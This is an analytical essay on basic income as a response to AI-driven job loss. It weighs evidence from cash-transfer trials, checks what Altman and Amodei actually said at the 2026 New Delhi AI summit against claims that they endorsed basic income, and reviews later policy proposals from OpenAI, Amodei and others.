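Most participants in the German trial had jobs. From June 2021 to May 2024, 122 people received €1,200 a month, while 1,580 others served as a control group, according to Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's *Study design*. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* says about 140,000 private donors paid for the study. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, KVIA reported, and earned between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, according to The Brussels Times.

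*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients neither left the labour market nor significantly reduced their hours. Their mental health and life satisfaction improved, and they used nearly 8% of the money to support charities, relatives or friends. An account from the Frankfurt School calls the difference in unemployment "a statistical zero" and contrasts it with earlier assumptions that employment could fall by up to 27%.

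The German trial makes a fall of 27% very unlikely, but it cannot rule out a fall as small as the American one. If 90% of people in both groups would have had jobs anyway, chance alone could easily move that share by five points in either direction in a group of 122, more than the 4.1-point fall in Texas and Illinois. The German and American results on employment are therefore compatible, even though supporters and opponents of basic income cite them against each other.

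The results on wellbeing differ more. Perhaps money is more liberating for someone with a steady job who lives alone than for a parent behind on the rent, but neither trial tested this.

### What trials leave out

A three-year payment is an imperfect test of a lifelong one. Someone who knows the money will stop has a good reason to keep a job that would be hard to get back. A teenager would be unwise to count on the money when deciding whether to train as a nurse.

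Under standard economic theory, a three-year trial should greatly understate the effect of a permanent payment. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that people who spread the money over their whole lives would save about 90% of it and spend only about $95 a month more than the control group. They would hardly change how much they work. But recipients spent nearly everything as it came in, so they probably treated the money more like a permanent income. This makes the American estimates more useful than the theory implies, at least for the first few years. The Kenyan plan lasts 12 years, but we can learn little about Americans' career choices from how Kenyan shopkeepers respond to it.

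Trials are also too small to change the economy around them. The Texas and Illinois recipients lived in 19 counties, and no employer there had to raise wages because 1,000 people had extra cash. In Kenya, where whole villages got the money, wages for farm and construction work rose. The value people put on their land rose by more than they had received in cash. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. They think workers from outside the villages took over the wage work that villagers gave up. If every village in the country received the payment, there would be no such outsiders, so employers would have to pay more or leave jobs unfilled.

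GiveDirectly is now running a larger programme in Malawi, paying about $700 each to as many as 230,000 adults in two districts. Knight (2026), in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*, cites an estimate by the economist Dennis Egger that each dollar from GiveDirectly's programmes generates about $2.50 of local economic activity over 30 months, with only marginal price increases. But this money comes from outside the local economy. If a government taxes one household to pay another, the first household has less to spend, so the boost is likely to be much smaller.

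Taxes also affect work. In the example of the $12,000 basic income with a 20% tax, the person who earns $60,000 gains nothing overall but keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar she earns, so she may turn down overtime. None of these trials imposed such a tax, so none measured this effect. The tax could also lead richer people to work more, to make up for what they pay. Vivalt and colleagues found that extra money reduced the earnings of better-off participants more than those of the poorest, and losing money might have the opposite effect. A donor-funded trial can't show which effect would be larger.

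The American trial also provides little evidence about replacing existing benefits. Its organisers worked to protect recipients' other benefits, and supporters got a law passed in Illinois for this purpose. The organisers also excluded households receiving certain disability benefits and people in subsidised housing, so that nobody would lose important support. These are some of the people who would have the most to lose if a basic income replaced their current benefits.

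Above all, none of these trials took place in an economy where machines had replaced much human labour. Employment in Texas and Illinois was recovering quickly, and a recipient who quit could reasonably expect to find another job. Some evidence suggests that this affected how much recipients worked. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients cut back on work more in Texas, where employment was growing faster, than in Illinois. They suggest that people may leave a job more readily when jobs are plentiful. If so, people might be more reluctant to quit in a collapsing labour market. But Texas also had lower living costs and less generous public benefits, which could also help explain the difference.

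### Whether people stop working or waste the money

Supporters of trials can reply that trials, whoever funds them, test two of the most common objections to basic income: that people will stop working and that they will waste the money.

On work, the reply holds up fairly well for payments of the size researchers have tested. People did not give up work in large numbers in any of the five trials, and the fall in work in Texas and Illinois was modest. A similar fall would add to the cost of a national scheme, though Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the government would lose only about 4 cents in tax per dollar paid out. But few American households could live on $1,000 a month, so most recipients had little choice but to keep working. Tripling the result would therefore not reliably show what they would do with $3,000.

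The evidence that recipients don't waste the money is strongest in poor countries. Egger says that hundreds of papers contradict the old worry that people spend cash payments on alcohol or become dependent on the payments. The Kenyan payments did not increase alcohol purchases, according to *For Years Now, GiveDirectly has been Conducting the World's Largest Test*. The American evidence is weaker because the surveys missed much of the spending, and the category that grew most in dollars includes alcohol and gambling as well as groceries. People disagree about whether leisure is a waste. Vivalt and colleagues argue that policymakers should take seriously how much recipients value time away from work.

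But if AI leaves employers with little use for human labour, as Amodei fears, the economy will lose little when people who receive cash work less. It will matter more whether they can live well for years without a job, and the trials offer little guidance on that. Most of the American recipients had jobs by the end, and their gains in wellbeing had disappeared by then. The Finnish recipients, who were all unemployed at the start, felt better than the control group, but their payments lasted only two years and they could still hope to find work.

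## What was said in New Delhi, 16 to 20 February 2026

Altman and Amodei both gave their main speeches on Thursday 19 February and joined a meeting with Prime Minister Narendra Modi that afternoon. Amodei also appeared on stage with Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded and chairs the Indian IT company Infosys. Altman gave several interviews that week. Digital Watch published transcripts of the four Thursday sessions, and neither man mentions basic income in any of them.

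Software produced these transcripts and made some mistakes. *Fireside Conversation* (2026), Digital Watch's transcript of the talk with Nilekani, puts the number of users of India's payment system UPI at 500 billion, but he gave it as 500 million later that day. The title of Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* appears as "machines of love and grief". Other errors are harder to notice because they read well. Digital Watch's version of Altman's keynote has two sentences about worrying about safety that are missing from a cleaner transcript on Dailymotion, and he probably never said them. An error like that could in principle have replaced a mention of basic income. But the two versions agree word for word on what Altman said about the social contract, and the garbled passages in the other sessions are about other subjects.

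### Altman's open question

Altman told the summit that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He thought early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. He said such a system would at some point run a major company better than any executive ("certainly me") and do better research than the best scientists. He added that OpenAI could be wrong about this.

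He then set out three beliefs that guide the company. The first is that control of AI should be widely shared, because control by one company or country "could lead to ruin". The second is that safety depends on society's defences as well as on well-behaved models, since somebody could use a freely available biology model to create a pathogen. The third is that many people should have a stake in shaping AI, because nobody can predict how it will develop.

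He raised the social contract while explaining how much is still unknown. He listed superintelligence that serves dictators and new kinds of war between countries, then said that OpenAI did not know how to think about "when and whether" countries would need "new forms of social contracts". He wanted more debate across society "before we're all surprised".

Altman did not call for a new social contract. By saying "whether", he allowed that countries might never need one, and he did not say what it would contain. In 2017 he had been more specific, using the same phrase for a yearly share of GDP for every citizen.

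In the economic part of his speech, Altman talked mostly about prices. He expected AI and robots to make many goods and services much cheaper, with government policy as perhaps the only limit. But lower prices only help people who have money to spend. If prices and a woman's pay both halve, she can buy as much as before, but if she loses her whole salary, she will have nothing to spend once her savings run out. Someone would then have to support her, though lower prices would make that less expensive.

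Altman said that jobs would "get disrupted" and that it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways", a comparison he repeated to investors in March. But he was optimistic about work in the long run, arguing that people care much more about other people than about machines and that "we always find new and better things to do". He said that our jobs would have looked silly to people 500 years ago, and he hoped that people 500 years from now would look to us like "impossibly rich people playing games".

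People who were impossibly rich would not need wages, but Altman did not explain how everyone would become rich, or what someone who loses a job in 2028 should live on until then.

Altman came closest to discussing basic income near the end, when he said it was "not enough to just give people tools and wealth" and that people also needed "agency and power". By that standard a monthly payment is insufficient, because it lets people buy things without giving them any say over the AI systems behind the economy. Amodei made a related point in 2025, saying that democracy depends on the average person having economic leverage. A supporter of basic income might still find Altman's remark encouraging, because it assumes that people will receive some of the wealth.

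Altman proposed spreading control of AI widely and accepting that "some things are going to go wrong", so that one thing would not go "mega wrong". He didn't say how a person without a job would get a share of that control. He had previously proposed giving people company shares or computing capacity, but in New Delhi he only mentioned "extremely unbalanced compute" as a problem that superintelligence might have to help solve.

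### Amodei on growth and disruption

Amodei had spoken that morning for just over five minutes, by Digital Watch's count, much of it about Anthropic's new office and partners in India. He named three risks: AI systems that act on their own, misuse by individuals and governments, and "economic displacement".

He believed AI would "greatly grow the economic pie". But because it was happening so fast, he thought it might lead to "a time of disruption", which companies and governments should work together to manage.

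The growth Amodei promised doesn't remove the reason for the worry about displacement that he raised in the same speech, because workers' total income can fall while the economy grows. If an economy grows from $100 billion to $150 billion while the share that goes to workers falls from 60% to 30%, their total income drops from $60 billion to $45 billion. People who fear a lasting fall in demand for labour have something like this in mind.

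Anthropic already published statistics on how AI affects jobs. Amodei said it would help manage the disruption by sharing more of them with the Indian government and by bringing together economists, labour leaders and policymakers. He did not mention taxes, although three weeks earlier he had written that governments would have to act through progressive taxation. Perhaps he thought a short speech as a government's guest was the wrong place to raise the subject.

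Amodei's conversation with Nilekani was mainly about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. The moderator, the lawyer Rahul Matthan, asked why Amodei had recently said that AI would take a long time to affect society. Amodei answered that companies adopt AI much more slowly than developers improve it. He thought AI's economic impact could still grow a lot even if the technology stopped improving that day.

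Slow adoption complicates Amodei's warnings about speed. It gives workers and markets more time to adjust, but it can also make job losses more sudden when they come. A bank that waits until 2031 to adopt AI will get the models of 2031, and may then cut in one year the jobs it would otherwise have cut over five. Amodei didn't discuss which outcome was more likely.

He said displacement was particularly relevant to India. He hoped that existing companies "large and small" would prosper alongside AI developers, and that philanthropy would help the benefits reach everyone. This was the closest he came to redistribution in any of the three sessions. Unlike a basic income, which people can claim as a right, philanthropy depends on donors' choices.

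Amodei was most optimistic about growth. He had previously wondered whether AI could raise growth in rich countries to 10% a year, and for India he now wondered about "20 or 25 percent growth", which he admitted sounds absurd. He said India can still catch up by adopting what richer countries already do, and he saw technical skill and an eagerness to use AI there, but he gave no calculation. When Matthan asked how governments could unlock such growth, Nilekani replied, "If I get 10, I'll be happy."

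An economy growing 10% a year is 2.6 times its original size after ten years, and one growing 25% a year is 9.3 times. Either rate would make income support easier to afford. Payments that cost 5% of national income today would cost about 1.9% after ten years at the lower rate and 0.5% at the higher one, if the number of recipients and the real value of each payment stayed the same. But a government would still have to collect the money and decide to spend it this way, and neither man discussed that.

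### Nilekani's warning about a backlash

Nilekani thought how quickly AI spread would decide whether the public accepted it. He saw a race to the top and a faster race to the bottom. If AI only produced deepfakes or raised people's power bills, he said, "there's going to be a backlash".

He compared this with globalisation, which he said had become a "train wreck" because of blue-collar workers' resentment. He expected white-collar workers' resentment to do the same to AI. India is heavily exposed to this because IT services make up about 8% of its GDP, according to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026).

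Nilekani's remedy was to show people "profound, useful cases of AI", such as tools that help farmers earn more or children learn better. That might well satisfy people who see only deepfakes and higher bills, but it would do little for a programmer who has lost her job. Globalisation made many goods cheaper, but workers whose factories closed often lost far more than they saved. If Nilekani's comparison is right, it supports compensating the people who lose from AI at least as much as it supports building better applications for everyone else.

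Nilekani had some reason to be confident about the applications. He was the architect of Aadhaar, the biometric identity system that covers 1.4 billion people, and he listed it alongside UPI and "the world's largest cash transfer system" as proof that India can bring technology to a billion people. This was the only mention of cash payments in the conversation. A country with such a system could pay a basic income more easily than most, but Nilekani was talking about diffusion and did not suggest one.

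He had just launched an initiative to create 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030, with Anthropic, Google and the Gates Foundation among the partners. A pathway is a sort of playbook that covers the technology, its safeguards, the data and how to get institutions on board. He said that an AI system for farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra took nine months to build. Ethiopia used the lessons to do the same in three months, and Amul, a dairy cooperative of 3.6 million farmers, then built a similar system for cattle in three weeks. According to the dates he gave that afternoon, Amul actually took nearly five weeks, from a first meeting on 8 January to the system's launch on 11 February.

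Both men also had a business interest in the spread of AI. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* reported that Anthropic had announced a partnership with Infosys and that OpenAI had signed one with the Tata Group. Amodei said he hoped to "jointly win" with Indian companies. The summit was a poor occasion for either man to dwell on what Infosys's employees might live on if AI did their work.

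### The meeting with Modi

In the afternoon, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw asked roughly 28 chief executives to keep their remarks to Modi short. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), Amodei again offered to help track AI's economic effects. He encouraged other companies to publish statistics on how people use their models, as Anthropic does. He said companies and the government could "mitigate any of the disruptions" if they combined their data.

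Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just said that AI could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times as fast, and Altman repeated the comparison. "No company or person or country is equipped to help society navigate that change," Altman said. He expected a "huge disruption to many ways of life" and "major things to mitigate", but did not say what those things were or how to mitigate them. He wanted countries to introduce AI step by step and work out together how to proceed.

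Trial and error suits software because a company can withdraw a bad version. Lost careers are harder to reverse, and governments can take years to design a benefit, pass a law and start paying people. Waiting for clear evidence of mass unemployment could therefore leave many people without support for a long time. But a government that acts early might build an expensive system for job losses that never come. Altman's step-by-step approach doesn't settle when governments should start, and in his keynote he had left open whether they needed to.

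Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, talked more directly about who would get the money. He warned that a few powerful companies could create an "extractive economy" and said that everybody needed to "take a share of the value creation". He proposed open-source AI, which anyone can modify and run without paying the original developer for access. This could leave more of the profit with Indian companies that use AI, but a clerk replaced by an open-source model is no better off than one replaced by a commercial model.

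The investor Vinod Khosla proposed free AI tutors, doctors and agronomists for everyone, linked to Aadhaar, according to Digital Watch's summary. These services would be universal, like a basic income, and could be very useful to a family that lives far from a doctor. But they would not give people money for expenses such as rent, and BIEN's definition of basic income excludes services.

### Altman's interviews

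Just before the summit, Altman wrote an article about what he thought India needed. Business Today's *Ahead of India AI Summit 2026, Sam Altman backs India* (2026) reported that he warned of a "capability overhang", meaning that people have AI tools but can't yet get much out of them. He recommended teaching people to use AI, including training for knowledge workers, and said that computing power and energy would help decide which countries lead.

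During the summit he told a reporter that AI would "definitely impact the job market". In a short clip on Dailymotion, he said he had "no doubt" that people would find lots of better things to do this time. When the news agency PTI asked him about the concentration of power, he said that putting all AI in the hands of one company or country would be "disastrously bad", according to Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power*.

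Altman's longest interview was on 20 February, when Anant Goenka of *The Indian Express* questioned him for an hour at a live event called Express Adda. Neither Stellar Moments' detailed summary nor Krasnova's selection of his answers, *"I'm not a pessimist." Sam Altman on white-collar jobs, AI autocracy*, mentions basic income. He may have said something about it that both left out, but they cover his views on jobs and economic power at some length.

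Altman told Goenka that previous technological revolutions had also caused panic about jobs. NDTV quotes him as saying that each one "has found new jobs on the other side". He thought society had too much inertia for work to change as quickly as people in the AI industry predict, though the change would eventually be huge. He said the way he had learned to write software, for example, was now "effectively completely irrelevant".

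Altman expected AI itself to improve quickly. Asked about the resignation of a safety researcher at Anthropic, he agreed that the world was not prepared and predicted "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". So he and Amodei agreed in New Delhi that AI was improving much faster than society was adopting it. Altman treated slow adoption as a reason for calm about jobs, whereas Amodei still warned of a period of disruption.

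Two outlets quoted one of Altman's answers differently. According to Northeast Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*, he said that people "panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution, and they were shockingly wrong". In Stellar Moments' version, they were "shockingly wrong about what the new jobs would be". The shorter version implies that they had no reason to panic. In the longer one, Altman claims only that they could not foresee jobs such as running an AI company or being a YouTube influencer. The longer version is probably closer to what he said, because it includes these examples.

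The longer version is also a better argument. Nobody today can list all the jobs of 2060, but that is no evidence that there won't be any. Still, handloom weavers who expected to lose their living were often right, even if their grandchildren found other work, and income support is for people in their position.

Krasnova reports that Altman also talked about a recent hospital visit where a nurse looked after him, and said he would have been very unhappy with a robot, however intelligent. This fits his view that people will always want other people to do some jobs, although a nurse can only earn a living if patients, insurers or the state can pay her.

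Altman said that start-ups with one to three people now achieve what once took much larger companies, and he saw this as evidence that AI can spread economic power. It may do so for people who start companies. But if three people can do what once took thirty, a business can also manage with 27 fewer employees.

Altman also asked the audience to imagine how many GPUs they would like working for them. Some people say a thousand, he said, and for eight billion people that would be eight trillion chips, far more than the industry can deliver soon. This resembles his 2024 idea of universal basic compute, but he was describing how much computing power people might want and did not say that everyone should receive a share.

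### How the basic income story may have started

Altman and Amodei are said to have called for a new social deal at the summit and named basic income as one response, but no readily available news report from that week attributes such a statement to either of them.

At the meeting with Modi, Vaishnaw told Amodei that a picture of Amodei and Altman had already gone viral. Journalists also covered the two men together. Early on Thursday evening, The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) reported on their speeches and one by the founder Vishal Sikka, and described their shared concerns as safety risks and fair access to AI. The Tribune's *Altman backs PM Modi’s democratisation of AI* covered both men too. If the heads of two rival companies had endorsed universal basic income on the same day, it would probably have made the headlines.

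The "new social deal" may come from Altman's question about social contracts. TechStory repeated his forecast for 2028 and wrote that it "necessitates a total rethink of our economic and social contracts". Altman had only said that OpenAI did not know how to think about when or whether countries would need new social contracts. A reader who saw TechStory's article but not the speech could easily think Altman had recommended the rethink.

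He had reportedly been more definite on an earlier visit to India, in 2023. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI will make certain jobs obsolete* summarised an interview in which he stressed that governments urgently needed new "socioeconomic contracts". He also said, "In two generations, we can adapt to any amount of labour market change". Two generations is about 50 years, longer than most people's careers, so even if he was right, many displaced workers would need another source of income for the rest of their working lives. Someone searching for Altman's views on jobs in India could easily mistake this interview for one from the 2026 visit.

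The reported mention of basic income may come from another interview with an Indian host, the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, in August 2025. Business Today's *‘–2% interest rates’* (2025) reported that Altman imagined basic income becoming a reality. He also predicted that "as society gets richer, redistribution will increase". That is a forecast, but it is much closer to the reported version than anything in the New Delhi transcripts.

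Later articles could have strengthened the impression. A June opinion piece in Addis Fortune (2026) states that Altman has advocated a universal basic income, then turns to his warnings about concentrated power. The first claim is true of his career as a whole, but because concentrated power was one of his main subjects in New Delhi, a reader could think he had raised both there.

For Amodei, the most likely source is his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which mentions basic income as a possible answer. Matthan referred to the essay on stage and asked Amodei how he would rewrite it for India. This was a good opportunity to bring up basic income, but Amodei talked about medical research and economic growth instead. A reporter who looked up the essay afterwards might have used its sentence about basic income as background.

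The story may have grown out of the summit speeches and older material. Someone may also have heard a remark that no transcript records. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman To Interact With IIT Delhi Students* announced a conversation between Altman and Khosla on 20 February at IIT Delhi, an engineering university, followed by an "Ask Me Anything" session. A student could well have asked about basic income there. Altman also spoke privately with Modi that week. A remark by Altman on either occasion would not show that Amodei said the same, or that the two men called for anything together.

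### What the summit adopted

The summit had three official themes, People, Planet and Progress, and seven working groups. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the groups' subjects included human capital, inclusion and social good, so they were an obvious place to discuss incomes.

The New Delhi Declaration sets out seven broad principles, which *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* lists as wider access to AI resources; empowering people; economic growth that benefits society; security and trust; the use of AI in science; skills and education; and sustainability. None is specifically about income support, taxes or unemployment insurance. The principle on skills and education comes closest to jobs. The declaration is nonbinding and general enough that governments can endorse it whether they plan a basic income or reject the idea. The United States and China both endorsed it.

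Dataquest's *AI Impact Summit Day 4* reported that companies making the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments would share "anonymised and aggregated insights" to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. Amodei said in his keynote that Anthropic was joining the commitments.

Data on how people use AI could help governments notice a change early. If accountants used to ask an AI model to check their work and now ask it to do whole audits, the companies that run the models could see the shift before any effect appeared in unemployment figures. But the data might not show what happened to the accountants, because usage could look the same at a firm that used the time saved to take on more clients and at one that stopped hiring graduates.

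Governments have the other information needed, in payroll and tax records. Anonymised data on AI use cannot be matched to individual workers, but a statistics office could compare it with employment and pay by occupation or region. If bookkeepers' use of AI rose sharply in one state and their employment then fell there faster than elsewhere, that would be useful evidence, though not proof, that AI was the cause. A government deciding between temporary help and a permanent basic income would also need to know how long people stay out of work and what they earn in their next job, little of which appears in conversations with an AI model.

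It is unclear whether companies have since shared more than they would have anyway. Anthropic was publishing its statistics before it joined the commitments, so its later releases don't by themselves show that the commitments changed anything. Amodei also spoke of exchanging information with the Indian government, which might happen privately. Better evidence of a change would be figures on jobs from a company that had published none before February 2026.

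## What the two men proposed after the summit

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper of policy ideas. Less than seven weeks earlier, Altman had said in New Delhi that the company did not know how to think about new social contracts. Over the next few months, he moved further away from fixed cash payments and towards public ownership of AI companies. Amodei, who had doubted in 2024 that basic income would be enough, said in June that governments might need it if job losses turned out to be large and permanent.

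### OpenAI's April paper

Eleven of the paper's 20 ideas concern the economy, and nine concern safety and oversight. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter from the same day, lists all 20 and does not mention basic income. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "early and exploratory". Altman told Axios that they were a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

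OpenAI wants governments to rely less on taxing wages because AI may shift income from labour to capital, Business Today (2026) reports. OpenAI's paper suggests higher taxes on corporate income, on "sustained AI-driven returns" and, "at the top", on capital gains, which are profits from selling assets such as shares. It also suggests looking into taxes on automated labour. The passage, quoted in Fortune (2026), gives no rates.

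A tax on automated labour would be the hardest of these to define. If an accountancy firm dismisses five of its ten accountants and gives their work to an AI model, officials could count five automated jobs. They would have none to count at a new firm that started with five accountants and the same model, even though both firms do the same work with the same staff.

The public wealth fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth from AI. This would be a big change in the United States, where the richest 10% own 93% of all shares, according to Noema. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI does not specify where the initial money would come from and says policymakers and AI companies should work this out together.

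One reader of the newsletter posted a rebuttal from "my bot". Its objection is that the fund is circular, because it depends on tax revenue, which depends on people having jobs. That is wrong if companies pay in shares, because profits from replacing workers would then make the fund's holdings more valuable.

Help for people who lose work would come in two stages. Governments would first make sure that unemployment insurance, food aid and Social Security can serve very large numbers of people. They would then design extra support, including cash, training and wage insurance, that expands automatically once disruption from AI passes a set threshold. In New Delhi, Altman had left open when governments should start. With an automatic trigger, Congress could debate the threshold now, and payments would begin later without another vote.

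OpenAI's list gives no figure for the threshold, and deciding what to measure is difficult. If the trigger were an unemployment rate of 7%, an ordinary recession could set it off, which may not matter much, since people need help in a recession too. It would be worse if AI ruined many careers without the rate ever reaching 7%. This could happen because a graduate who gives up looking for work does not count as unemployed, and a freelance designer whose income halves still counts as employed. A trigger that also used figures on pay and on the share of young people in work would catch more of these cases.

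TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* reports that OpenAI also wants governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay or output. If a trial works, the employer could make the shorter week permanent or give people more paid leave. Someone who now works 40 hours would have to produce 25% more per hour, and their hourly pay would rise by the same proportion. An employer whose staff become that productive could instead keep the 40-hour week and lay off a fifth of them, so few employers will volunteer for the shorter week unless somebody pays them to. The shorter week would save jobs compared with those layoffs, but it wouldn't help people who have already lost theirs.

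Several other ideas would apply without any trigger. Health insurance, pensions and training would follow workers from job to job. People who care for relatives would get direct support, the closest idea on the list to paying people outside the labour market. A "right to AI" would make access affordable for everyone. This is more modest than universal basic compute, because people could use AI but would have nothing to sell.

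### Altman turns from cash to ownership

Altman explained his own preference on 30 April in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Knight dates the interview to May, but Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* gives the date as 30 April. It adds that Business Insider reported the remarks on 6 May, which may explain the difference.

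Altman said, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did." In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks also quotes him as saying that a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He still thought cash could be useful, but as AI upsets the balance between labour and capital, he wanted everyone to gain from the same growth through shared ownership of computing capacity, company shares or something else.

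Altman's position had changed less than this suggests. His 2017 plan would already have paid people a share of GDP, and his 2021 plan would have paid them mostly in company shares. He had become less enthusiastic about the 2016 idea of a fixed sum that covers the basics.

A fixed sum does have the weakness he describes. If the economy doubles and recipients still get $12,000 a year, they fall far behind the people who own the machines. But governments can solve this by raising the payment in line with GDP, without giving anyone shares. The case for ownership therefore needs a further argument, and he has long argued that people with a stake in the economy will want it to succeed.

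The trial in Texas and Illinois may also have influenced Altman. He reportedly raised $60 million for it, including $14 million of his own money, and Asia Business Daily discusses its mixed results alongside the interview. But the reasons the article attributes to him concern who owns the gains, and better trial results would not have changed those.

On 1 June he made a different complaint in an interview with CNBC (2026). He said the public hears from AI companies that most jobs may go, that AI will be smarter than they are at everything, that "we will give you some basic income", and that they won't really have a role. "That's horrible," he said. He thought people wanted to know how they would stay in control of their future and whether their families could still have fulfilling lives.

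A dividend does no more than a basic income to give someone a role. Computing capacity might do a little more, for a person who has something to build with it. For most people a role means a job, and Altman had become more hopeful about jobs. He told CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were also hiring the most, although he said he wasn't sure how things would turn out. (Growing companies tend to hire more people and buy more software anyway, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs.)

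### Amodei's steps towards income support

Amodei published his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June. The same day, Anthropic promised an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic impact, including trials of policies it considers promising (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*).

Amodei fears an economy stuck on "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". He writes that people who lose their jobs need both an income and a sense of purpose. He considers purpose more important in the end, but doesn't think policy can directly provide it. He is optimistic that people can find it themselves, since they still devote their lives to chess although machines play it better. Policy can give them time to do so by slowing job losses and supporting the people who suffer them. On this view, the fact that a basic income gives nobody a role is not an objection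 to it.

His first step is to measure what is happening, because governments have data that AI companies lack. The second is a set of incentives to keep people in work: tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, better matching of workers to employers, and wage insurance. He would readily accept some cost and inefficiency because he expects AI's productivity gains to make up for them.

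Wage insurance, as he describes it, pays people the difference between their old salary and a lower new one. A paralegal who earned $70,000 and now earns $45,000 as a court clerk would get $25,000 a year, which makes it less painful to start over in a new career. She would get nothing until she found a job. But if the insurance covers the whole difference, she has no financial reason to prefer a job at $45,000 to one at $30,000, and employers have less reason to offer the higher salary. Covering half the difference would leave her some incentive to take the better-paid job.

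The third step, long-term income support, is meant for a world with too few jobs. Amodei would take it only if job losses were large and permanently lowered the demand for labour. A sharp but temporary shock would not be enough, nor would the permanent loss of a few occupations.

He gives no figure for "large", and nobody can tell early on whether a loss is permanent. American unemployment rose in the 2008 financial crisis and did not return to its December 2007 level until late 2015. An official who concluded in 2011 that the jobs were gone for good would have been wrong. But if officials wait eight years to be sure, many families will have spent their savings before help arrives. OpenAI's automatic threshold has an advantage because it depends only on how bad things are now. A government could start payments on that basis and decide later whether to make them permanent.

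Amodei does not say which "relevant companies" he would tax to pay for a basic income. A tax on AI developers would probably make AI more expensive for everyone who uses it, including hospitals and schools. A tax on businesses that replace staff with AI might discourage them from hiring people they could later want to replace. He also suggests a higher capital gains tax, but owners usually pay that only when they sell. A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $10 billion owes nothing on the gain while she keeps them, so much of the revenue could arrive years after the job losses.

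Altman still sees some use for cash, and Amodei is open to ownership, since he also mentions "universal capital accounts" as an alternative. He doesn't explain them, but the usual idea is that the government opens an investment account for each person and puts money or shares into it. Fortune (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours something similar. He would use shares in AI companies to fund Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children.

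### How large a stake

According to Fortune (2026), Altman had also privately pitched a government stake in AI companies to Trump administration officials, well before Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much more drastic version on 2 June. Sanders wanted a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, to fill a public wealth fund. Hajdari (2026) reports that Altman asked to meet Sanders. According to UNB, Altman told him that he supported public ownership but not this proposal.

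By July Altman had put a figure on his own proposal, suggesting that the leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to an American fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1–5% for OpenAI and describes the shares as a donation that would need no taxpayer money.

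Five per cent is small even compared with Altman's 2021 plan, which would have taken 2.5% of every large company each year and so collected as much in about two years. Senator Bernie Sanders's office values the fund in his bill, which would hold 50%, at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A 5% stake would be worth a tenth of that, or $700 billion, which at a 4% return would pay each of 250 million adults about $110 a year.

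A donation also depends on every company being willing to give. If OpenAI gave up 5% and its competitors gave nothing, only OpenAI's owners would lose. This may be why Altman wants the leading companies to act together.

In August, OpenAI awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and challenge the ideas in its April paper, according to *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026). It had announced the grant programme in April, offering up to $100,000 in money and up to $1 million in credit for its models.

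Amodei's June essay was still the source for his views in November. Wilkins (2026), in *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used*, quotes it and calls him one of the chief proponents of universal basic income. This is an exaggeration because the essay mentions basic income once, as one possible mechanism in a future Amodei hopes to avoid. Wilkins was writing about a Wall Street Journal profile, which reported that before Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, he had defended using immersive video games to prevent unrest once AI had taken everyone's jobs. It is unclear whether he still believes in the idea.

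### Khosla's tax cut and Musk's high income

Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested early in OpenAI, wants to end income tax for most Americans, according to Fortune (2026). A single person who earns $50,000 would save roughly $4,000 a year in federal income tax. Someone who has lost her job and has no income would save nothing, so the plan mainly helps people who keep their jobs.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, promises much more. Knight quotes his prediction that work will be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as little as 10 or 15. Musk expects a "universal high income" and says there will be "no need to save money". In the quotations, he doesn't explain who would pay. People who save and turn out not to need the money will have gone without some holidays. But someone who stopped saving at 45 and lost her job at 50 would be in serious trouble if Musk were wrong, because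 no law entitles her to a high income.

### Cash or ownership

A fixed cash payment is easier to live on than shares. A tenant who gets $1,000 a month knows she can pay $900 in rent. If she gets shares instead, she has to wait for a dividend or sell some, and each share she sells reduces her future income. The people who need money soonest will sell first. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies, and many people quickly sold theirs for very little.

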